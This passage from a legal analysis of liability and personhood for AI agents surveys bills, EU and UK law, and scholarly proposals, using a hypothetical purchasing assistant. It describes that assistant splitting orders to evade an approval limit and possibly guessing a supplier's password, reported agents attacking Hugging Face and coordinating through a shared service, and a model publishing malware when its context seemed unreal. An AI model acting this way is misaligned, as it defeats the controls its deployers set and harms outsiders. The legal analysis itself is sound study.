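- Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.

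The Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. 葉's summary does not make clear whether the operator or the agent must be reckless. If it is the agent, courts would again have to decide whether software can have a state of mind.

Under the rule for developers, if the purchasing assistant guessed a supplier's password, the supplier would not need to find a person who intended the break-in. It could argue that the developer knew its model could hack and did too little to prevent it. The firm would be liable only if it met the stricter test for operators, unless building the assistant also made the firm a developer.

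Since many current models can hack, most cases against developers would probably depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. That is close to a negligence standard, which is unusual for a serious crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The bill's defenders could point to American food and drug law, under which courts have convicted executives who did not intend a violation but had the power to prevent it. Those convictions are also controversial because they do not require intent, and they are usually for minor offences. The argument for the bill's civil liability is much stronger.

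Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would go further on compensation. On 7 October 2026, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a text circulated for comment before a bill is formally introduced, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor reporter Nicholas Wu (2026) explains that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

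The visitor is a third party, so this rule could help when nobody was careless. Who would pay depends on who counts as the developer, which could be the company that trained the model or the firm that turned it into a purchasing assistant.

If the company that trained the model has to pay, it can fairly object that it never saw the firm's instructions and could not have stopped the order. One reply is that it can spread the cost over all its customers and refuse to supply firms that use its model carelessly. It could also ask the firm to agree to cover such losses. The Future of Life Institute's *product liability model bill one pager* (2026) describes a bill, drafted by this campaign group for legislators, that would prevent frontier developers from shifting their liability to other businesses in this way.

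Under the same model bill, a frontier developer counts as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters it substantially and unforeseeably. Adding instructions and a payment system would hardly count as such an alteration, because business customers buy models for that purpose. A victim such as the visitor could recover full damages from the developer, a distributor or a deployer, and the companies would then have to divide the liability according to how much each contributed to the harm.

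The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a stricter bill. Under its *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), only frontier developers would be liable, and only for catastrophic harm, but claimants would not have to prove a defect. A single injury from cleaning products would presumably not qualify. Both model bills, like AB 316, rule out the defence that a model "acted on its own".

### Degrees of autonomy

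Another way to avoid choosing between tool and agent is to use a scale. The European think tank interface has proposed classifying AI agents by their autonomy, drawing lessons from UK law on automated vehicles. Responsibility would then depend on how much a system does without its user.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, allocates responsibility for a self-driving car without deciding whether the car is a tool or an agent. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" who does not have to watch the road. If the car then runs a red light, that person has not committed an offence. The car can require the user to take over, and once the time allowed runs out, the user is responsible again.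 Under a 2018 statute, the insurer compensates people injured while the car is driving itself and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

Two features of this system would be useful for AI agents. The law sets out in advance who is responsible at each moment, and it does not hold people responsible for failing to supervise something they were told could run unsupervised. If a provider told firms that its purchasing agent could run unattended, it could not easily blame them later for failing to check the orders.

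But a car's owner cannot usually give it new abilities. The firm gave its assistant access to stock records, email and payments, so it resembles a carmaker more than a passenger. AI agents also have no equivalent of the British safety standard, which requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Driving is one activity with a long record of accidents, while people use the same AI agent for purchasing, research and programming.

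The EU's AI Act instead uses autonomy to define which systems it regulates. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so the Act covers models that stay fixed after training as well as ones that keep learning. AB 316 contains a similar definition.

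The Act's strictest rules for AI systems mostly depend on what a system is for, and the Act does not assign levels. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if a manager makes every decision, but a purchasing assistant that works alone probably is not. If the firm started using its assistant to rank applicants, the firm would generally take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, but giving the assistant a bigger budget would not have this effect. National law and the new product liability directive, not the Act, determine who compensates the visitor.

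### Classifying a deployment

A level that a developer assigns before release may soon be wrong, because so much of what an agent can do depends on its deployment context. Four ordinary changes could affect the purchasing assistant:

| Change | Who makes it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The approval limit rises from £10,000 to £50,000 | The firm | The assistant places much larger orders alone |
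| A stored note records that small orders go out the same day | The assistant | It finds a way round the approval limit |
| A new model replaces the old one | The developer or the firm | It plans further ahead, or becomes more cautious |
| A sales agent replaces a supplier's salesperson | The supplier | Software working for someone else influences its plans |

Most managers would see only the first as giving the assistant more autonomy. But OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack suggest that changing the instructions and surrounding software can also make a large difference.

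Classifying the configured deployment would therefore make more sense. British law already does something similar for cars by authorising a self-driving feature for specified places or conditions, such as motorways. An equivalent for the assistant might cover orders from approved suppliers up to a weekly total, with no contracts longer than three months. The firm would have to review the classification whenever it changed the model, the permissions or the connected programs.

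No regulator could examine every deployment, so firms would mostly classify their own deployments. They would have an incentive to describe their systems as closely supervised. A firm could claim that a person approves each order even if that person barely looks at it. Courts would have to examine what supervision actually took place, as they do when a company calls its staff independent contractors.

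Developers would still need to test the model separately, because different models can behave very differently in the same situation, as they did when Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents. A firm that buys a model could hardly discover such differences on its own, but it knows far better than the developer what it has connected the model to.

The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. Anyone classifying just one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have assumed that the agent worked alone, as OpenAI intended. To account for what happened, the classification would have had to cover everything the agents could reach, including the shared service they turned into a message board.

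## Proposals that recognise AI systems as agents or persons

Some lawyers want to give AI systems their own legal standing. A legislature can grant the elements of legal personhood separately. A company, for example, can own property and go to court but cannot vote. An AI system could likewise have duties without rights, or the power to make contracts for others but not to own anything.

Any rights or legal status a legislature grants must have a holder, and that holder is hard to identify in a system like the purchasing assistant, whose model, instructions and memory can all change.

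### Treating conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay would change the law least. They regard intent as a device for allocating responsibility and not as a report on anyone's inner life, and they point out that courts already convict companies, which have no minds. They separate three layers that people often run together:

- status, which determines who is a legal person and has rights
- attribution, which determines whose acts and intentions count as whose
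- governance, which consists of liability rules, regulation and insurance.

A court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to a company without giving the system any legal status. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do so. The right-hand column applies them to the purchasing assistant.

| Factor | The purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: how far the system goes beyond its instructions | High, since it chose the contract and the split orders itself |
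| Persistence: whether it adapts to obstacles and keeps its goal | High, since it found a way round the approval delay |
| Reliance: whether its design leads people to trust it | Moderate, since it writes to suppliers in the firm's name |
| Opacity: whether anyone can explain what it did | Partial, since logs show its steps but not the model's workings |
| Context: whether the setting is risky or the people vulnerable | Low for stationery, higher for chemicals |

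They set no weights or thresholds for the factors, and they accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. But only the first two factors are evidence of purpose. A lift that stops at random floors is opaque, and a hospital is a risky place to install it, but neither fact makes its stops more deliberate. Opacity and context are reasons to demand less proof from an injured person, and a court could say so without mentioning intent.

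The approach is most useful when a system deceives an outsider. If the firm's human buyer won a discount by lying about future orders, the firm would generally be liable for the deceit even if it had been careful. Treating the same false statement by the assistant as intentional gives the supplier the same claim. The approach does not help with the split orders, where the firm is the victim, because it makes little sense to say that the firm intended to deceive itself.

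Gervais and Nay also argue that an AI system's autonomy increases the deployer's exposure to liability. A principal who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, so the instruction to keep stock up at the lowest cost would count against the firm in the dispute over the twelve-month contract.

They consider the objection that this is personhood under another name, and give three replies. Attribution settles one legal question at a time, whereas personhood brings many consequences at once. Liability always ultimately falls on a human being or a company. And the system gains no right to sue, own property or claim constitutional protection. These replies are convincing, and they mean the proposal needs no stable bearer of rights or duties, since the system never holds any. But a court still has to choose between the developer, the deployer and others, and the factors offer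 little help when the actions of all of them combined to produce the conduct.

### Looking through the system to people

Mukherjee and Chang, who proposed functional equivalence, have also designed a method for finding the people behind an AI system's conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of legal fiction (something courts treat as true for a purpose while knowing it is not). Corporate personhood is an "opaque" fiction because the company stands between its owners and the people it harms. The paper proposes a "permeable" fiction, in which a court would examine an AI system as if it had intentions, foresight and a standard of care, but only to judge the people who built and used it.

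In their example, a user asks one AI agent for a report on market trends, and it launches others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The programs cannot be sued, and the user asked for nothing unlawful. A court would look at three characteristics of the system, then draw a graph of who and what influenced the outcome and divide the blame. For the visitor injured by the gas, the inquiry might go like this:

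1. The system's goals serve as evidence of human intent. The assistant's goal was low cost, which suggests carelessness at most. If a developer had rewarded a system for getting round copyright protection, that would be evidence of an intention to infringe.
2. Its ability to predict outcomes serves as evidence of what people could have foreseen. The assistant could read the safety sheet, and its model had almost certainly learned that some cleaning products are dangerous together.
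3. Its safeguards serve as evidence of how careful people were. Nobody had made it check chemicals.

The second step could be far too broad. Developers train language models on text about nearly every known danger, so if everything in that text counts as the developer's knowledge, almost every harm would be foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang compare a developer to a drug company whose own trials predicted a side effect, but people at the drug company read its trial results. Mukherjee and Chang leave it to the courts to set the limits of this idea.

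The first step has the opposite weakness. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goals as the encoded will of its human creators. This fits a reward that engineers wrote down, but not the sub-goal of keeping each order below £10,000, which the assistant formed while it was running. A court could not trace that sub-goal to any person's will.

They draw support from a doctrine that lets courts combine the knowledge of several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. An appeal court upheld the bank's conviction for failing to report the withdrawals, holding that the jury could combine what different employees knew. Similarly, one employee at the purchasing firm knew that approvals were slow, and another may have known that the ordering system checked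 each order separately. Together, these facts would help to prove that the firm was careless. But combining employees' knowledge does not create an intention that none of them had.

Operational Agency handles changing behaviour well because the graph can show which model, notes and permissions the assistant had on the day in question.

### Duties without personhood

An AI system could also owe legal duties directly. O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would owe these duties without becoming persons or gaining rights. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the proposal builds on agency law, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law whatever the principal wants. Without that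 assumption, principals could profit from crimes by delegating them.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that an AI agent's conduct either complies with a law or does not, whatever legal category the agent belongs to. A legal duty can therefore have meaning for an AI agent that no one can sue, because engineers can test whether it complies and train it to do so. Earlier proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code, but language models can read the statutes.

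If the purchasing assistant followed the law, it would not guess a supplier's password, which is the kind of case that existing law handles worst. The proposal would not affect the twelve-month contract, which was legal, or the split orders, which broke the firm's rule but probably no law. If the assistant guessed the password anyway, an existing rule, such as negligence, would still have to determine who compensates the supplier.

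*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises another difficulty: some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A buyer may ask a supplier for a quotation as often as necessary. If thousands of AI assistants asked every second, the supplier could not do business, though none of them would have broken a rule written for human buyers. Legislators would have to amend such rules.

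It is also unclear which "agent" has the duty to follow the law. A model that follows the law in every test may still break it when its context suggests that nothing is real, as one of Anthropic's models did when it published malicious software. The duty therefore makes most sense for the configured system, and someone would have to retest that system whenever its instructions or permissions changed.

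### The power to bind others

Samir Chopra and Laurence White go further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), proposing that the law treat suitable programs as legal agents of the people who use them. This would depart from the Restatement's rule that programs are instruments. The twelve-month contract would then bind the firm if the program had actual or apparent authority to make it, as with a human buyer.

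Their theory also holds that a program knows a fact, roughly, if it acquired the information reliably and can readily use it in its work, and that its principal then counts as knowing the fact too. If a supplier left a zero off a price and the assistant registered the mistake, the firm would also have known about it and could not keep the benefit of the deal. This addresses a gap left by *Quoine*, where the court looked at what a programmer knew.

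Chopra and White discuss programs that have discretion and wrongly generalise from deals their principal liked to one the principal would reject, which fairly describes the twelve-month contract. Mukherjee and Chang therefore understate the scope of this theory when they object that it was made for predictable software such as a shopping website.

In Germany, Gunther Teubner (2018) argues for giving software agents partial legal capacity. They could represent people and bind them to contracts, but would own nothing, because an agent that acts only for others needs no property. German law similarly lets a child of seven make a contract on an adult's behalf, since the consequences fall on the adult.

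Teubner's other concern is broken contracts. Suppose the firm has promised a supplier to keep its prices secret, and the assistant quotes them to a competitor to get a better offer. As Waltermann explains, a program cannot breach a contract under current German law, so the supplier bears the loss if the firm shows that it did nothing wrong itself. Teubner would treat the assistant like a human helper, making the firm liable for its failures.

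Partial capacity can leave outsiders worse off. Teubner's rules and Chopra and White's rules allow the firm to argue that the assistant exceeded its authority, which the instrument rule does not. If the supplier had no good reason to believe that the assistant could commit the firm for a year, the contract would fail, and the supplier could not claim its losses from the assistant because the assistant owns nothing.

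Roman law had a partial solution to this problem. Slaves had no legal personality, but many traded with a fund called a *peculium*, which legally belonged to their owner. Mukherjee and Chang describe two of the rules. The owner was liable for the full amount of any transaction the owner had ordered, and for other transactions only up to the value of the fund. Under these rules, if the firm gave the assistant a fund of £20,000, a supplier could recover no more than that for a contract the firm had not ordered. However, the firm's arrangement is closer to that of a Roman owner who had appointed a slave to run a business, and such an owner was fully liable for contracts within that appointment. The comparison applies only to the liability rules. Roman slaves were people whom the law wrongly denied standing, and the rules can be adopted without believing the same of a purchasing assistant.

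Anna Beckers and Teubner extended the argument in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which chooses the rule according to how people and machines work together:

- When someone delegates a task to a system, that person answers for the system's wrongful decisions as for a human assistant's.
- When human and machine contributions merge so that nobody can separate them, the enterprise behind the combination is liable.
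- When many connected systems cause harm and nobody can identify one that did it, the industry pays through a fund.

The second rule covers results that nobody can trace to a human or a machine, and the third covers agents that nobody can count. But one incident can fit more than one description. The split orders look like delegation, but they depended on both an employee's record and the assistant's own note. The classification hardly matters when the same firm pays either way, but it would matter if the supplier's sales agent had suggested splitting the order. The firm would then have a reason to call the incident a failure of connected systems so that the fund would pay.

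Chopra and White's legal agent and Teubner's representative both need an identity, since somebody has to know who had authority. A firm could meet this need by giving authority to a role, such as "whatever software answers this address", much as companies authorise "the purchasing manager" and later hire a different one. The role stays the same when the model changes, but the new model may not behave like the old one.

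### Electronic persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), which began much of the modern debate, Lawrence Solum asks whether an AI system could be a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. Solum imagines software that first advises a human trustee, then makes most of the decisions, and finally replaces the human. One objection is that a program could not compensate people whose money it lost, but Solum answers that it could be insured. A harder objection is that a trustee needs judgement, because the document that sets up a trust cannot cover everything that may happen to it.

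Solum also considers giving such a system constitutional rights, and answers the "missing-something" argument that machines lack a soul, consciousness, feelings or some other essential quality. He thinks we could not confidently say this of a system that behaved like a person in every way and whose inner workings supported the comparison. The law could make the purchasing assistant a person for commercial purposes without resolving these questions. The assistant would then owe the firm loyalty, and the firm could sue it for evading the approval limit, though the claim would be worthless unless the assistant had assets or insurance.

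In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, with responsibility for making good any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. The resolution described a smart robot as having at least some physical support, so a software-only purchasing assistant might not have qualified.

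An EU advisory committee rejected the idea within months because people might use it to escape liability. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, and an expert group that advised the Commission took the same view in 2019. The Commission never proposed the status, and the Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

According to Gervais and Nay, Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger think the proposal failed because it never made clear which rights and duties it would give to whom. Buocz and Eisenberger see personhood as only a bundle of legal rules, so they think one should judge the rules rather than the label. The resolution also did not specify which thing would be the person. An AI agent, unlike a robot, has no body that someone can mark with a number.

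### Companies run by software

A company is a legal person, so software that controls one can own property and make contracts through it. Shawn Bayern (2015) described how to arrange this under American law. The founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, though two companies could perhaps avoid this by owning each other. A simpler version avoids the problem by keeping a human owner who takes no part in decisions.

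LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) regards software control of companies as a threat. Software can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries, companies can move quickly to a friendlier legal system, and governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. A program could therefore use a company to accumulate wealth while hiding that it was a program. Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025) is more open to AI managers that are themselves legal persons, but considers them desirable only if they create more value than AI does as a tool.

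Argentina may go further. On 29 May 2026, its government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. These companies would have limited liability and tax advantages, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026). The bill, which would replace a company law from 1972, has raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, as Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The government's allies revived the Senate committee's debate in August, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. The bill was still a proposal in late September, when iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026) described AI experts' alarm about it.

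Harari told the Davos audience that AIs are obviously not persons. After President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*, Harari attacked it, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues think Milei's instinct is right but that the bill lacks the necessary controls. Their own proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

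1. A human founder registers the company and discloses who really owns it. Later changes of ownership also go on the public register.
2. The government issues the company a secure digital certificate. Without the certificate, nothing an AI system does counts in law as the company's act.
3. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other systems.
4. The company owns the money and computing power that these systems need, so a court can take them away.

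The register solves the problem of "thin" identification by connecting each certified act to a human owner, who could be liable for harm that they could reasonably have prevented. "Thick" identification, finding a lasting unit with coherent goals, is supposed to follow from self-interest. Whatever its goals, an AI system needs computing power to pursue them. A manager trying to keep the company's resources will share control only with systems that have the same goals, and will watch the others closely. Companies that choose badly will waste their resources and close. Those that survive will act like single agents and avoid breaking the law, because damages would cost them resources.

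If the purchasing assistant ran an A-corp that belonged to the firm, the twelve-month contract would bind the A-corp. When prices fell, the firm could lose its investment in the A-corp but would not have to honour the contract itself. This is much better for the firm than the result under the instrument rule. A well-advised supplier would ask for a deposit or a guarantee from the firm before signing.

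The certificate identifies whoever makes a contract or a payment, because those acts have no effect without legal recognition. Breaking into a computer doesn't require that recognition, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had no reason to present a certificate. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the computing power those agents ran on would belong to some registered company, but that helps only if unregistered agents find it hard to get computing power elsewhere. They accept that new laws would have to make registration compulsory in some areas, and *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives finance and healthcare as examples.

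*The Static Agent Assumption* accepts Arbel and colleagues' diagnosis but objects that the A-corp presupposes persistent AI agents whose level of intentionality is stable. This is a serious problem for systems whose behaviour depends so much on context. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the A-corp does not need each agent to be stable, just as a company can outlast its staff. The register provides something stable to sue, but it cannot guarantee that anything inside the company will respond to being sued. The owner could put another copy of the same model in charge of a new company.

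Selection may not favour lawful companies. It favours companies that keep their resources, which they can do by obeying the law or by not getting caught. Even where selection does favour lawful companies, it works slowly, and people may suffer the harm that ruins a bad company before it closes.

Some of the benefit is available without creating new legal persons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects that belong to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against the agent's legal authority before it took effect, and the responsible person could revoke that authority. If the purchasing assistant's entry had forbidden contracts longer than three months, the check would have blocked the twelve-month one. It would have missed the split orders unless someone had written a rule about weekly totals. Like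 the A-corp, this system has little control over unregistered agents, but the owner of a registered agent remains fully liable for it.

### Shells that cannot pay

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) make the best-known case against personhood in *Of, For, and By the People*. They accept that the law could make AI systems persons, but call it "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They worry that people would use such persons to shield themselves from liability, and that the systems would violate other people's rights and no one could hold them to account, since a court cannot imprison a program and a program may have no money.

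They illustrate the danger with the International Tin Council, a body that governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, leaving enormous debts, and the English courts held that its member states did not have to pay them because the Council was a separate legal person.

Ordinary companies can have the same effect. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian in New York was hit by a taxi belonging to a company that owned two taxis and carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The same man held shares in ten such companies. The state's highest court held that the facts alleged did not allow the claim against him to proceed, and said that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. A firm with a thousand AI assistants could similarly put each in its own company, using software to do the paperwork.

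The visitor injured by the gas would suffer most from this. A supplier can demand a guarantee before dealing with a company that has no assets, but the visitor had no chance to negotiate with whoever bought the floor cleaner.

Waltermann replies that people could use an AI person to avoid liability only if the law let them. A legislature can make both the system and its owner responsible, as it often does with an employee and an employer. It could also require insurance or minimum capital. These answers work, but they weaken the case for personhood. If the owner has to pay anyway, making the assistant a person adds nothing to the visitor's compensation. The remaining argument for personhood is Arbel and colleagues' argument that sanctions would change how AI systems behave, which depends on whether the systems respond to them.

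### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho has prohibited it since 2022 and Utah since 2024, and Mukherjee and Chang cite both statutes as current law in 2026. Both statutes also cover things such as animals or bodies of water. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and legislators in Ohio and Missouri have proposed bans.

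James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, is proposing a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or being used to avoid criminal liability. The liability provision resembles California's ban on the autonomy defence. It could stop defendants from blaming the software, but prosecutors would still have to prove any state of mind the offence requires.

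These bans would block electronic persons. They do not obviously affect Gervais and Nay's proposal or Operational Agency, neither of which gives AI systems rights or duties. They also may not stop software from running a company. If the purchasing assistant managed a limited liability company in Idaho, the legal person would be the company, whereas the state's ban applies to AI.
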